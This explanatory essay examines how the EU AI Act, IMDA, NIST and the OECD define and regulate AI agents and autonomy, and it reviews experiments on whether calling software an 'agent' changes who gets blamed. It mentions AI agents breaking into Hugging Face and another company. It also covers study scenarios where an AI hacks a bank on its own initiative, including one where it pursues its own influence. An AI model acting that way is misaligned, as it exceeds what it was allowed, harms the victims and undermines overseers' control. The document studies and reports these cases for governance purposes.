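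### The definition of an AI system

Article 3 of the Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". The system may adapt after deployment. For explicit or implicit objectives, it infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments.

The legislators took most of this definition from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries whose 2019 recommendation on AI already contained the phrase about varying levels of autonomy. They explain in Recital 12, part of the Act's preamble, that they stayed close to the work of international bodies for legal certainty, convergence between countries and wide acceptance. These are good reasons to share a definition, but they would have supported any other definition the OECD had chosen.

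The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, did not include autonomy in its definition of AI. The definition covered software that generated outputs for human-defined objectives and was built with any technique on a list, including machine learning and statistical methods. Negotiators later added autonomy and the requirement that the system infer. Critics had complained that the list covered ordinary statistics, and the inference requirement is the part of the new definition that addresses this complaint.

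Recital 12 describes autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" together with an ability to operate without human intervention. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), first published in February and formally adopted that July, require very little autonomy. A system meets the requirement if it generates an output that no human has controlled manually or specified exactly, even if a person has to supply every input. The requirement excludes only systems that people operate entirely by hand.

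The guidelines also treat the capacity to infer as the source of a system's autonomy. If that is right, any system that meets the Act's inference requirement also meets its autonomy requirement, which therefore excludes no further systems. The guidelines are not binding, so the Court of Justice of the European Union could still interpret "autonomy" more strictly.

### Five programs under the definition

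The European Commission itself classified spreadsheets, a chess program and a spam filter. The classifications of the two booking programs and every entry in the autonomy column come from applying the Commission's reasoning.

| Program | Autonomous enough? | Infers? | AI system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet formula that takes 10 per cent off large orders | Arguably | No | No |
| Chess program that searches ahead by fixed rules | Yes | Not enough | No |
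| Spam filter trained on labelled emails | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Script that buys the cheapest flight under a fixed price | Yes | No | No |
| Travel agent built on a language model | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The spreadsheet formula produces thousands of discounted prices that nobody typed in, but the Commission excludes ordinary spreadsheets because they follow fixed human rules without any learning, reasoning or modelling. The spam filter is an AI system because it learned from labelled examples how to sort mail. It would still be one if it learned nothing further, because adaptiveness is optional.

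The chess program would be goal-directed by Bengio et al.'s standard, but the Commission excludes it from the Act as a "classical heuristic" because it applies predefined rules and doesn't need to learn from data first. The Act does cover the spam filter, although few people would call it an agent.

The two booking programs, a script and a language model, both search for flights and spend the customer's money. The script may be more independent, if it buys without asking while the language model waits for the customer's approval. Yet only the language model falls under the Act, because Recital 12 excludes systems that run solely on rules written by people. Whether the Act covers a program therefore depends on how developers made it, and hardly at all on how much it does by itself.

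This boundary is unclear. The guidelines list search among the logic-based AI techniques, but exclude a chess program that works by searching. They also exclude systems that improve or speed up established methods such as logistic regression, although a programmer can build a good spam filter with logistic regression. The Commission accepts that no exhaustive list is possible and wants each system to be assessed individually. Those assessments will involve arguments about statistics and programming, which a better account of agency would do little to settle.

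### What sets the duties

According to the Commission, the vast majority of AI systems carry no duties under the Act. The heavier duties fall on "high-risk" systems, and a system can become high-risk in two ways. It may be a safety component of a product, such as a lift or a toy, that already needs independent assessment under EU product law. Or its provider may intend it for a use listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, scoring creditworthiness or assessing students.

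Booking holidays is not on the list, so the travel agent is not high-risk. An employer could take the same language model, remove its access to payments and have it rank job applicants for a manager who makes every decision. That system would do less by itself, but it would be high-risk because a mistake could keep somebody from getting a job.

The division of work between people and machines does matter for one exemption. A system with a listed use is exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or only does preparatory work for a human assessment. A program that finds duplicate applications could qualify, but one that profiles the applicants could not, whatever the manager does afterwards. The Act frames the exemption in terms of how far the system influences a decision, which is close to Soltanzadeh's idea of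 agency as impact. However, legislators could easily have reached it from the ordinary concern that someone might lose an opportunity unfairly.

The General Data Protection Regulation, an older EU law, contains a similar test. Since 2018 it has given people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". In 2023 the Court of Justice considered a German credit agency that calculated scores for lenders and argued, in effect, that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. The right therefore depended on how much a human was involved in practice, even if a human was formally in charge. The court reached this conclusion without deciding whether the scoring software was an agent.

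For general-purpose models, the strictest duties depend on capability. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to belong in this category if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetical operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, using the criteria in Annex XIII. These cover the model's number of parameters, training data, computing power, types of input and output, test results, reach among businesses and number of users.

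Autonomy comes under test results, along with the model's ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use. It could decide whether the Commission designates a small model that is unusually good at working unaided. But in most such cases the Commission would have other grounds for designation, because a model that completes long tasks by itself will probably do well on other tests too.

### Human oversight under Article 14

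Article 14 comes closest to making a duty depend on a degree of autonomy. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Oversight measures must be commensurate with the system's risks, "level of autonomy" and context of use.

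Under the AI Act, a system's use determines whether its provider must meet the high-risk requirements, while its autonomy affects how the provider meets them. For example, a recruitment system that ranks 3,000 applicants for a manager and one that rejects most of them overnight are both high-risk. For the first, it may be enough to show the manager the reasons for each ranking and let him change it. Nobody can review the second system's rejections as they happen, so its provider might cap the number of rejections per hour, have a person check a sample, and make it easy to reopen a case.

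The Act does not define levels of autonomy, so a provider cannot look up what level 3 requires. A provider can therefore fit the measures to the system, but it can also describe the system as less autonomous than it is, as a carmaker can under California's permit scheme. A regulator would have to examine what the overseers actually do.

Article 14 is much more exact about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. An inspector can easily check whether this rule was followed. The rule depends on how the system is used, so it applies equally to a simple matching program and a sophisticated agent.

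Soltanzadeh's doubts about tired and trusting overseers also apply to these oversight requirements, and the legislators partly anticipated them. Article 14 mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, and a separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. But making overseers aware of the bias is a weak remedy. It would be better to test the oversight with planted errors, like false targets in a military exercise.

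These provisions have not yet had a serious test, because no provider has to defend its reading of "level of autonomy" until the high-risk rules apply. Those rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses in Annex III, and a year later to AI in regulated products. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as Sage IT's *How does the EU AI Act apply to AI agents* sets out.

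### The Commission on AI agents

The Act does not define "AI agent". In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer on its help desk for the Act, the European Commission observes that people use the term inconsistently. It offers only a broadly agreed minimum, which is that an agent takes in and processes input from its environment and, on that basis, executes actions that may affect the environment. Russell and Norvig's textbook definition is almost as loose.

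The Commission holds that the existing rules cover agents. The law firm ECIJA explains in *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026) that this is because an agent typically contains at least one general-purpose model and some kind of interface, and the combination can qualify as an AI system. Steptoe's *AI agents navigating emerging risks and compliance challenges under EU law* likewise finds no separate category for agents. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, was slightly more guarded in April 2026. Bertuzzi's *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems* (2026) reports her view that agents "mainly" have elements of general-purpose systems, and that the Commission's AI Office was still assessing the new risks.

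MLex's *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* covers a difficulty with this position: whether every agent qualifies as an AI system. The flight-buying script suggests that some do not. If "agent" includes software that follows fixed rules, as it did for Franklin and Graesser, some agents are outside the Act. The Commission avoids most of the difficulty by discussing only agents built on general-purpose models, the kind that currently worries people.

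The European Commission describes its views as preliminary and has invited bids for technical work on evaluating the safety and security of agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) maps the AI Act together with other rules that providers may have to follow on personal data, cybersecurity, online services and product liability, several of which can apply to the same agent at once.

Since 2 August 2026, providers of AI agents and other systems that interact with people have had to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations* (2026) announced guidance on this duty. According to AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*, the guidance gives AI agents as an example, but an agent that communicates only with other machines does not have to give the notice.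 An AI travel agent that telephones a hotel would therefore have to tell the receptionist that it is an AI, but would not have to give this notice when using the hotel's booking software, even though it is equally autonomous in both cases.

### Frameworks written for agents

Singapore, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the OECD have addressed agents more directly than the EU has, but none of this work is binding.

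| Source | What counts as an agent | Grading of autonomy | What the grade triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Software that plans, decides and acts over several steps towards a user's goal, with some independence | Four levels of human involvement | Nothing automatic; autonomy is one of nine risk factors |
| NIST | A generative model with tools that can change things outside itself | None in its 2026 request for information | Nothing |
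| OECD | A system that perceives and acts with some autonomy, using tools to achieve goals and adapting to changes | Four levels of action autonomy | Nothing |

Singapore's framework is the most detailed. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched it at Davos in January 2026, and MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as the first comprehensive guide of its kind for companies. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

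The May version of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) separates an agent's "action-space" from its autonomy. The action-space is the range of things the agent can do with its tools and permissions. Autonomy is the degree to which it can decide how to pursue a goal, and depends on its instructions and on how much people are involved. A coding agent that can read any file without asking but cannot change one has considerable autonomy and a small action-space. If it can change files and browse the web but needs approval for every step, it has a large action-space and little autonomy.

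IMDA uses autonomy to estimate how likely an agent is to go wrong, because an agent that chooses its own steps is less predictable than one following a fixed procedure. Other factors, such as access to sensitive data and whether actions are reversible, affect how bad a failure would be. The resulting advice is mostly about permissions. IMDA recommends that companies give an agent only the tools it needs, prefer access controls to written instructions that the agent might not follow, and require human approval for irreversible or high-stakes actions.

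Two companies in IMDA's case studies use grades in opposite directions. Dayos, which sells business software, scored each type of request to its IT help desk by the severity of a mistake, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check the work. The scores then determined how much autonomy the agent received:

- For about 60 per cent of requests, such as password resets, the agent acts without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks.
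- For about 30 per cent, such as failed connections between programs, it diagnoses the problem and proposes a repair, which an engineer must approve.
- For the remaining 10 per cent, including security changes, it does nothing.

The pharmaceutical company MSD instead classifies the agent itself, using five "levels of agency" to determine which internal review it goes through. Agents at the lowest levels get a light check, and those at the middle levels get an impact assessment. Agents at higher levels may also need a review of their technical architecture and further testing. Before allowing the most autonomous agents, MSD is building controls that enforce its policies while an agent is running.

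MSD's scheme is the clearest example here of a grade of agency that has consequences. But its levels already take account of permissions, data and human oversight, so they are partly risk ratings. Dayos's order is better for a company that can choose how to set up its agent, because the company considers what could go wrong before deciding how much freedom to give the agent. MSD's approach makes more sense for a large company that has to sort many different agents quickly.

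NIST writes standards and guidance but does not regulate. Its general 2023 framework for managing AI risk borrows the OECD's phrase about varying levels of autonomy. In January 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public how to secure AI agents against threats such as hijacking. The request focused on systems that can make lasting changes outside themselves, a criterion based on what an agent can affect. The following month, the center began an initiative to encourage industry standards for agents.

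In the 2000s, a working group led by NIST rated the autonomy of unmanned vehicles by the complexity of their missions, the difficulty of their surroundings and their independence from human operators. In its work on securing software agents, NIST has so far considered what the agents can change and how an attacker might take control of them, without grading their autonomy.

The OECD working paper *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (February 2026) compares existing definitions with the OECD's own definition of an AI system. According to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, all 18 sources reviewed in the paper mention objectives and outputs, but only four mention data. The OECD paper reserves "agentic AI" for several coordinated agents that divide up tasks and pursue complex objectives over long periods.

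It also distinguishes autonomy, the capacity to act without direct human involvement, from agency, which involves forming goals independently, reasoning over the long term and adapting a strategy. A thermostat has autonomy but not agency. At the lowest of the four levels of action autonomy, a system only recommends actions. At the second it acts if a person approves, at the third it acts unless a person stops it, and at the fourth it acts entirely alone. These levels are simple enough for lawmakers to use, but the OECD attaches no duties to them.

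*Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site about the paper, calls conceptual precision essential for effective governance, which is very close to Moor's argument about conceptual vacuums. The paper supports a weaker claim, that officials from different countries will understand each other better if they use words the same way. The OECD leaves to later research the classifications that policymakers could act on, such as by level of autonomy or scale of impact.

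### Where the drafters found their concepts

The academic accounts of agency that reached these documents came mostly from computer scientists. When the OECD prepared its 2019 definition, its experts started from the agent in Russell and Norvig's textbook. The final definition omits the word "agent" and describes a system that produces outputs and influences environments. The EU then adopted the OECD's wording. Russell and Norvig's account, the loosest of those that Franklin and Graesser compared, has therefore had the most influence on AI law.

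The OECD's 2026 paper, to which Russell contributed, draws on the same textbook. It also cites the computer scientists Virginia Dignum and Frank Dignum, who argue that the real benefit of agentic AI would be its ability to take part in a social context. Their argument supports the paper's broader view of agents as parts of social and technical systems, but the paper's four levels of action autonomy do not depend on it.

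IMDA is unusually open about its sources. It adapted its description of an agent from the International AI Safety Report, a review by a large group of experts, and credits a World Economic Forum report for the distinction between action-space and autonomy. It cites Feng and colleagues for its levels of human involvement, but has four levels instead of five because it leaves out the consultant level. It also changes the lowest level so that a person approves every action but does not have to make the plan.

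Here a government adopted an academic scale within a year of its publication. The changes are sensible for IMDA's purpose, because a company deciding where to put approval steps needs to know when the agent must stop and wait, and the difference between giving advice and collaborating matters less. But IMDA adopted the roles without turning the controls that go with them into a matching list of requirements.

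### Agency or risk as the basis for tiers

In *What does it mean to be an agent?*, the legal scholar Meshandren Naidoo (2023) proposes grading AI systems by their agency as an alternative to the current risk tiers. The grade would help determine whether a system suits a particular domain, such as one involving social relationships or emotions.

Naidoo rejects consciousness as the test of agency because too much about it remains unresolved. Naidoo instead examines how a system's parts and their organisation give it its capacities. The marker of agency is semantic information, which is significant to the system and more than a signal. Naidoo claims that this approach is testable and can predict behaviour. If so, regulators could examine a system directly instead of guessing how customers will use it.

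Naidoo does not make the full case for replacing tiers of risk, however, and explicitly leaves aside a detailed comparison with existing approaches. Such a comparison would have to deal with programs that have little agency but do great harm. A credit-scoring formula has no goals and makes no plans, but it can keep thousands of people from getting a mortgage. Grading by agency would rank it below an AI travel agent that can plan a complicated journey and change the plan when a flight is cancelled, even though the worst the travel agent usually does is waste some money.

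In *Defining the Scope of AI Regulations* (2023), the legal scholar Jonas Schuett argues for the opposite approach, in which lawmakers avoid the term AI when they decide what a rule covers. He argues that a legal definition should not cover too much or too little, and that people should be able to understand and apply it. He finds that existing definitions of AI fail these requirements. He recommends that lawmakers start from the risk they want to reduce and name its sources, which may be a technique such as reinforcement learning, a use such as facial recognition, or a capability such as physically interacting with the environment.

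Schuett's objection to the term "AI" applies at least as strongly to "agent", as the disagreement over thermostats shows. People can agree much more easily on whether a program recognises faces than on whether it is an agent. His list still includes some of what accounts of agency describe. For example, the ability to affect the physical world is very similar to what Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call efficacy. A legislature that followed his advice might therefore regulate several components of agency without using the word.

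When tiers depend on intended use, a new use can move a system into a different tier, and general-purpose agents make this problem worse. Suppose a company buys an AI office assistant, and one employee asks it to book a train while another asks it to choose six candidates to interview. Under the AI Act, a company that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose can take on the provider's duties for it. The second request could therefore change the company's legal duties without anyone there noticing.

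Engin and Hand (2025), in *Toward Adaptive Categories*, argue from cases like this that static categories no longer fit. They propose tracking how decision authority, autonomy and accountability shift between people and machines, and responding when a system approaches a threshold. This would be useful inside a company that keeps good records of its agents. It is less suitable for a statute, because a business needs to know its duties before it starts, and a court needs to know which rules applied on the day of the harm.

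A fixed grade of agency would not solve the problem of the office assistant, because its nine o'clock and ten o'clock tasks differ in their effects on people, which are what the law is meant to address. The grade would be convenient because it would be available before the sale and would stay the same for both tasks, but it would not reflect that difference.

The case for regulating by agency is stronger when the danger does not come from a system's intended use. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were meant to take a test, so a risk tier based on use would have given little warning. The EU's duties for highly capable models fit such cases better. The accompanying voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, includes loss of control among the risks that providers should assess, and an agent's ability to work unaided is relevant to that risk. Providers can test this ability as one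 capability among others, without giving the agent an overall grade.

It is also risky to rely too heavily on any grade of autonomy. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which surveys eleven legal and policy frameworks, lists a "levels-of-autonomy fallacy" among the four kinds of mistake it finds in their definitions. Experience with cars and weapons supports some suspicion, since a single number can hide who does which part of a task. The AI Act avoids this problem by not numbering levels of autonomy, but companies therefore get less help in deciding what Article 14 requires of them.

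A more promising use of these ideas would be to attach duties to specific permissions. A legislature could require human approval, or a reliable way to undo the action, whenever software spends more than a set amount of someone else's money or permanently deletes records. IMDA already recommends such checkpoints. The rule would apply to the office assistant whatever its task, and an inspector could check it by reading the access settings. It could also cover the script that buys flights, which spends the same money but falls outside the AI Act.

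## Whether calling a system an agent changes who is blamed

If an AI system breaks into a bank, a reporter can write that an AI agent did it or that a company's software did. Both may be true, but only the second mentions the company. Some critics suspect that companies benefit from being left out, and psychologists have begun to test whether such wording affects whom people blame.

### The case against "agentic" and "autonomous"

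Timaite and Castelle (2025) argue in *Agents Without Agency* that AI researchers are wrong to treat agency as a property of individual systems. Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, they hold that agency is a status people attribute to one another, and sometimes to machines, when they interact, so it can vary with the observer and the legal setting. On this view, it makes no sense to say that a model's agency is "increasing", although more people may be treating the model as an agent.

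Timaite and Castelle take their account of agency from the anthropologists N. J. Enfield and Paul Kockelman, who divide it into flexibility and accountability. Flexible agents control their behaviour, design it to achieve something and anticipate how others will react. Accountable agents are open to praise and blame, have a right to act in certain ways and owe obligations to others. Timaite and Castelle compared six definitions from the 1990s with this list, including those of Franklin and Graesser and of Russell and Norvig. All six included control and the design of behaviour, but only one, by the multi-agent researcher Cristiano Castelfranchi, included any element of accountability. They find little agency in this fuller sense in language models, and suggest asking users whether they would give an AI agent a gift and expect one in return.

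"Analysing the agency of artifacts as a basis for research, design and regulation of autonomous technologies" warns that people who accept software as an agent may blame the software when it fails, instead of the company that made it. It also warns of "agency washing", in which companies use an AI's supposed agency to avoid liability, and argues that legal personality for AI would make this easier. It favours licensing instead, and points out that California has both granted and revoked permission for driverless cars to operate.

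The worry that companies could exploit the word "agent" does not depend on the theory, because they could do so even if agency were a property of individual systems. The theory also leaves a gap, because an authority that issues licences needs grounds for granting them. For a driverless car, these would include how well it drives without human supervision, which is a property of the car itself.

Johnson and Verdicchio (2017) had earlier made a similar complaint about the word "autonomy" in *Reframing AI Discourse*. AI researchers use it in its engineering sense, but the public associates it with human freedom and imagines a machine with a will and interests of its own. They also describe a "sociotechnical blindness", which means overlooking the people who fund, design, install and monitor a system.

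One of Johnson and Verdicchio's examples is a robot dog that learns that galloping saves battery power, and runs into a child. Andreas Matthias, who introduced the idea of the responsibility gap in 2004, thought nobody could justly be held responsible for such an accident. Johnson and Verdicchio reply that designers who gave the dog an incentive to save power and the ability to gallop should also have programmed it to avoid obstacles.

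This is a good answer about the dog, but they are less convincing when they argue that public fear is misdirected because hardware and programming limit what any machine can do. They cite a Microsoft chatbot that learned racial slurs from Twitter users but did not learn to use internet banking. An agent with a browser and permission to run code also has limits, but within them it can break into another company, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. The point about responsibility still holds, because people chose to give those agents their tools.

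### An AI that robs a bank

Neither paper measured whether the vocabulary changes whom people blame. The closest recent experiments are five studies with British and American participants, reported in Carro and Lagnado's *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026). In their basic story, a widely used AI hacks hundreds of accounts at the fictional Zonda National Bank after a conversation with a user called Henry Brown. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 on how far it caused the loss, how much it was to blame and how well it could have foreseen the result. They also judged how likely the loss would have been without that party. Each party had its own scale, so participants could blame the AI more without blaming Brown less.

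In the first study, 50 people read that Brown had asked the AI to "generate money quickly" and that it had decided by itself to hack the bank. On average they gave the AI 78 for blame and Brown 45. The second study, with about 160 people, compared three levels of AI agency:

- Low: Brown tells the AI to hack the bank.
- Medium: Brown asks only for money, and the AI chooses the method.
- High: Brown mentions that he wants funds for a political campaign, and the AI decides to acquire money to increase its own influence.

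Two further studies, each with about 160 people, reversed the roles of Brown and the AI or added the AI's developer. The average ratings for blame were:

| Version of the story | AI | Brown | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown orders the hack | 47 | 87 | – |
| Brown asks for money, AI chooses to hack | 74 | 50 | – |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hack | 73 | 49 | – |
| AI orders the hack, Brown carries it out | 57 | 87 | – |
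| AI asks for money, Brown chooses to hack | 26 | 94 | – |
| Brown orders the hack, developer had ignored a warning from its own tests | 49 | 88 | 78 |
| AI chooses to hack, developer had not tested it properly | 68 | 36 | 82 |

Carro and Lagnado found that people blamed Brown more than the AI when he ordered the hack, but blamed the AI more when he asked only for money. The effect sizes were 0.96 and 0.48, calculated by dividing the average gap between a participant's two ratings by how much that gap varied from person to person. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. Ratings of causality also reversed, with effects of 0.52 and 0.69. Letting the AI choose the goal as well as the method made almost no further difference, so participants seem to have cared mainly about who decided to break the law.

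They blamed the AI less than a person for the same choice. An AI that chose to hack the bank got 74 for blame, while Brown got 94. Other research is mixed. According to Carro and Lagnado's review, people blamed a robot less than a human or a company for the same decision in farming, but studies of automated vehicles found that people blamed the system more than the human.

The developer's blame hardly depended on the AI's autonomy. In one version, the developer knew from its tests that the AI could suggest ways to attack banks, but released it anyway to beat competitors. In the other, the developer had failed to test the AI adequately, and Brown had gone grocery shopping and left the AI unsupervised. The developer's blame ratings were 78 and 82. The developer's presence lowered Brown's blame from 50 in the second study to 36, even though he had now neglected to supervise the AI. The AI's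 rating did not change significantly.

Carro and Lagnado see this as evidence against the fear that nobody will be held responsible for autonomous systems. It is some evidence about public opinion, but participants had read exactly what the developer did wrong in the story. Participants in the first three studies had no developer to rate. News reports also often leave developers out, which is the blindness Johnson and Verdicchio describe.

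The final study divided the AI into a language model that planned the hack and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. When Brown had asked only for money, the tool got 79 for blame, the language model 70 and Brown 28. The word "agentic" may have contributed to the tool's higher rating, but the tool also made the illegal transfers.

All five studies have this difficulty. Carro and Lagnado acknowledge that greater agency always meant greater autonomy in their stories, because they did not vary the AI's efficacy, its generality or the complexity of its goals. Their results cannot separate the effect of agency from that of autonomy. The wording also changed with the events. Participants read that the AI "took the initiative" and decided "autonomously" when it chose the hack, and that Brown was "malicious" when he ordered it. Participants may have responded to what each party did, to these descriptions,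 or to both.

### Changing only the words

In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, Petersen and Almor (2025) compared two versions of a story that described the same events with different grammar. They analysed answers from 122 students at the University of South Carolina who had read about a language model called "Dr. A.I." In the story, several people who followed its advice on treating a cold went to hospital, and one died. The agent version said that Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended a dangerous home cure". In the instrument version, the recommendation "was generated by Dr A.I.", and the company was more often the subject of the sentence.

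The average ratings of responsibility were nearly the same in both versions. The AI averaged 50 in the agent version and 49 in the instrument version, while the company averaged 72 and 69. The company was therefore rated slightly more responsible under the agent wording, which was expected to reduce its responsibility. Petersen and Almor consider these averages uninformative because many ratings clustered at 0, 50 or 100. They used a regression model suited to such data that also accounted for each student's experience with AI. In this model, the agent wording reduced the company's responsibility (*p* = 0.036) and increased the AI's responsibility among students with little experience of AI (*p* = 0.032).

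This only weakly supports Timaite and Castelle's worry. Both results barely pass the usual significance threshold of 0.05, and they come from a single story. The company also had the highest average rating in both versions.

An older experiment found clearer shifts, but one of them went against the worry. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) begins with a portrait that the Paris art collective Obvious generated with an algorithm. Christie's sold it for $432,500 in 2018 after telling the public that it was "not the product of a human mind". All the money went to Obvious, with nothing for the programmer whose code the collective had reportedly adapted.

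Participants read about a similar artwork, which either sold at a prestigious auction or broke copyright law and led to a fine. The story described the AI either as a human artist's tool or as an artist itself. When it described the AI as an artist, participants gave more responsibility to the AI and to the technologist who had created the learning algorithm, and less to the human artist. They also assigned more of the money or the fine to the technologist and less to the human artist.

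In this experiment, describing the system as an agent made its user seem less responsible and its builder more responsible. The bank studies are broadly consistent with this, since Brown's blame fell sharply when the AI acted on its own initiative and the developer's did not. The evidence so far suggests that users gain more from the word "agent" than makers do. This still matters for holding companies to account, because many companies use AI that someone else has built. A bank that buys an AI system to assess loans, for example, is in Brown's position.

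### Opinions and liability

Carro and Lagnado argue that judgements of legal causation often rest on common sense, so intuitions like those of their participants could affect a close case. But legal liability also depends on who owed a duty to whom, what the claimant can prove and which defences the law allows. In California, for example, a defendant cannot argue that its AI caused the harm autonomously. Carro and Lagnado did not ask who should repay the bank's customers, so participants who gave the AI a blame rating of 74 might still have expected a person or a company to pay.

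Participants also read that "investigations confirmed" what had happened. In court, Brown and the developer would probably disagree about what he had asked for and whether better tests would have revealed the danger. Jurors would hear both sides and discuss the evidence, whereas participants in the bank studies answered alone and online, for less than a pound each. An effect of wording that is hard to detect after one short story might disappear during a trial. It might also grow if people saw the same wording in advertisements for years. The names of driving systems affect what drivers think is safe, so calling software an "agent" could affect how closely people supervise it, long before anyone has to allocate blame.

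### What the word "tool" can hide

Avoiding the word "agent" can also mislead people. Suppose a newspaper reports that Henry Brown used an AI tool to hack a bank. This is accurate if he ordered the hack, but if he asked only for money, it wrongly suggests that he planned the crime. Participants blamed him much less when he asked only for money, which is reasonable because he had not intended a crime. This difference is hard to express if we can speak only of users and tools.

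Epstein and colleagues mention a related danger, the moral crumple zone, in which people direct their anger at whoever is closest to a failure. Their example is a passenger who shouts at an airline employee about a cancelled flight the employee had nothing to do with. Someone who insists on finding a human behind every machine can make the same mistake by blaming the nearest person.

Johnson and Verdicchio themselves need a way to describe what software does unsupervised. They compare two programs that buy shares in the best available company. If two companies tie, one program asks its user to choose, and the other applies a rule such as alphabetical order. They call the second program more autonomous and add that such software is harder to predict, because people tend not to watch it and so do not know what input it has received. A customer choosing between the programs would want to know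 about this difference, whatever word the seller used to describe it.

Carro and Lagnado also caution that their participants may have held humans responsible partly because they assumed that people ultimately control even very advanced AI. That assumption could be wrong, and calling such a system a tool would encourage it.

A careful description can name the company and also say how independently its software was working. One could write that OpenAI ran hundreds of agents without approving each step, and that the agents broke into Hugging Face. Timaite and Castelle would probably still dislike the word "agents", but the sentence does not hide the company. To test whether the word still reduces the company's blame in such a sentence, researchers would have to vary "agent" and "tool" separately from whether a person had approved the break-in, which none of these experiments did.
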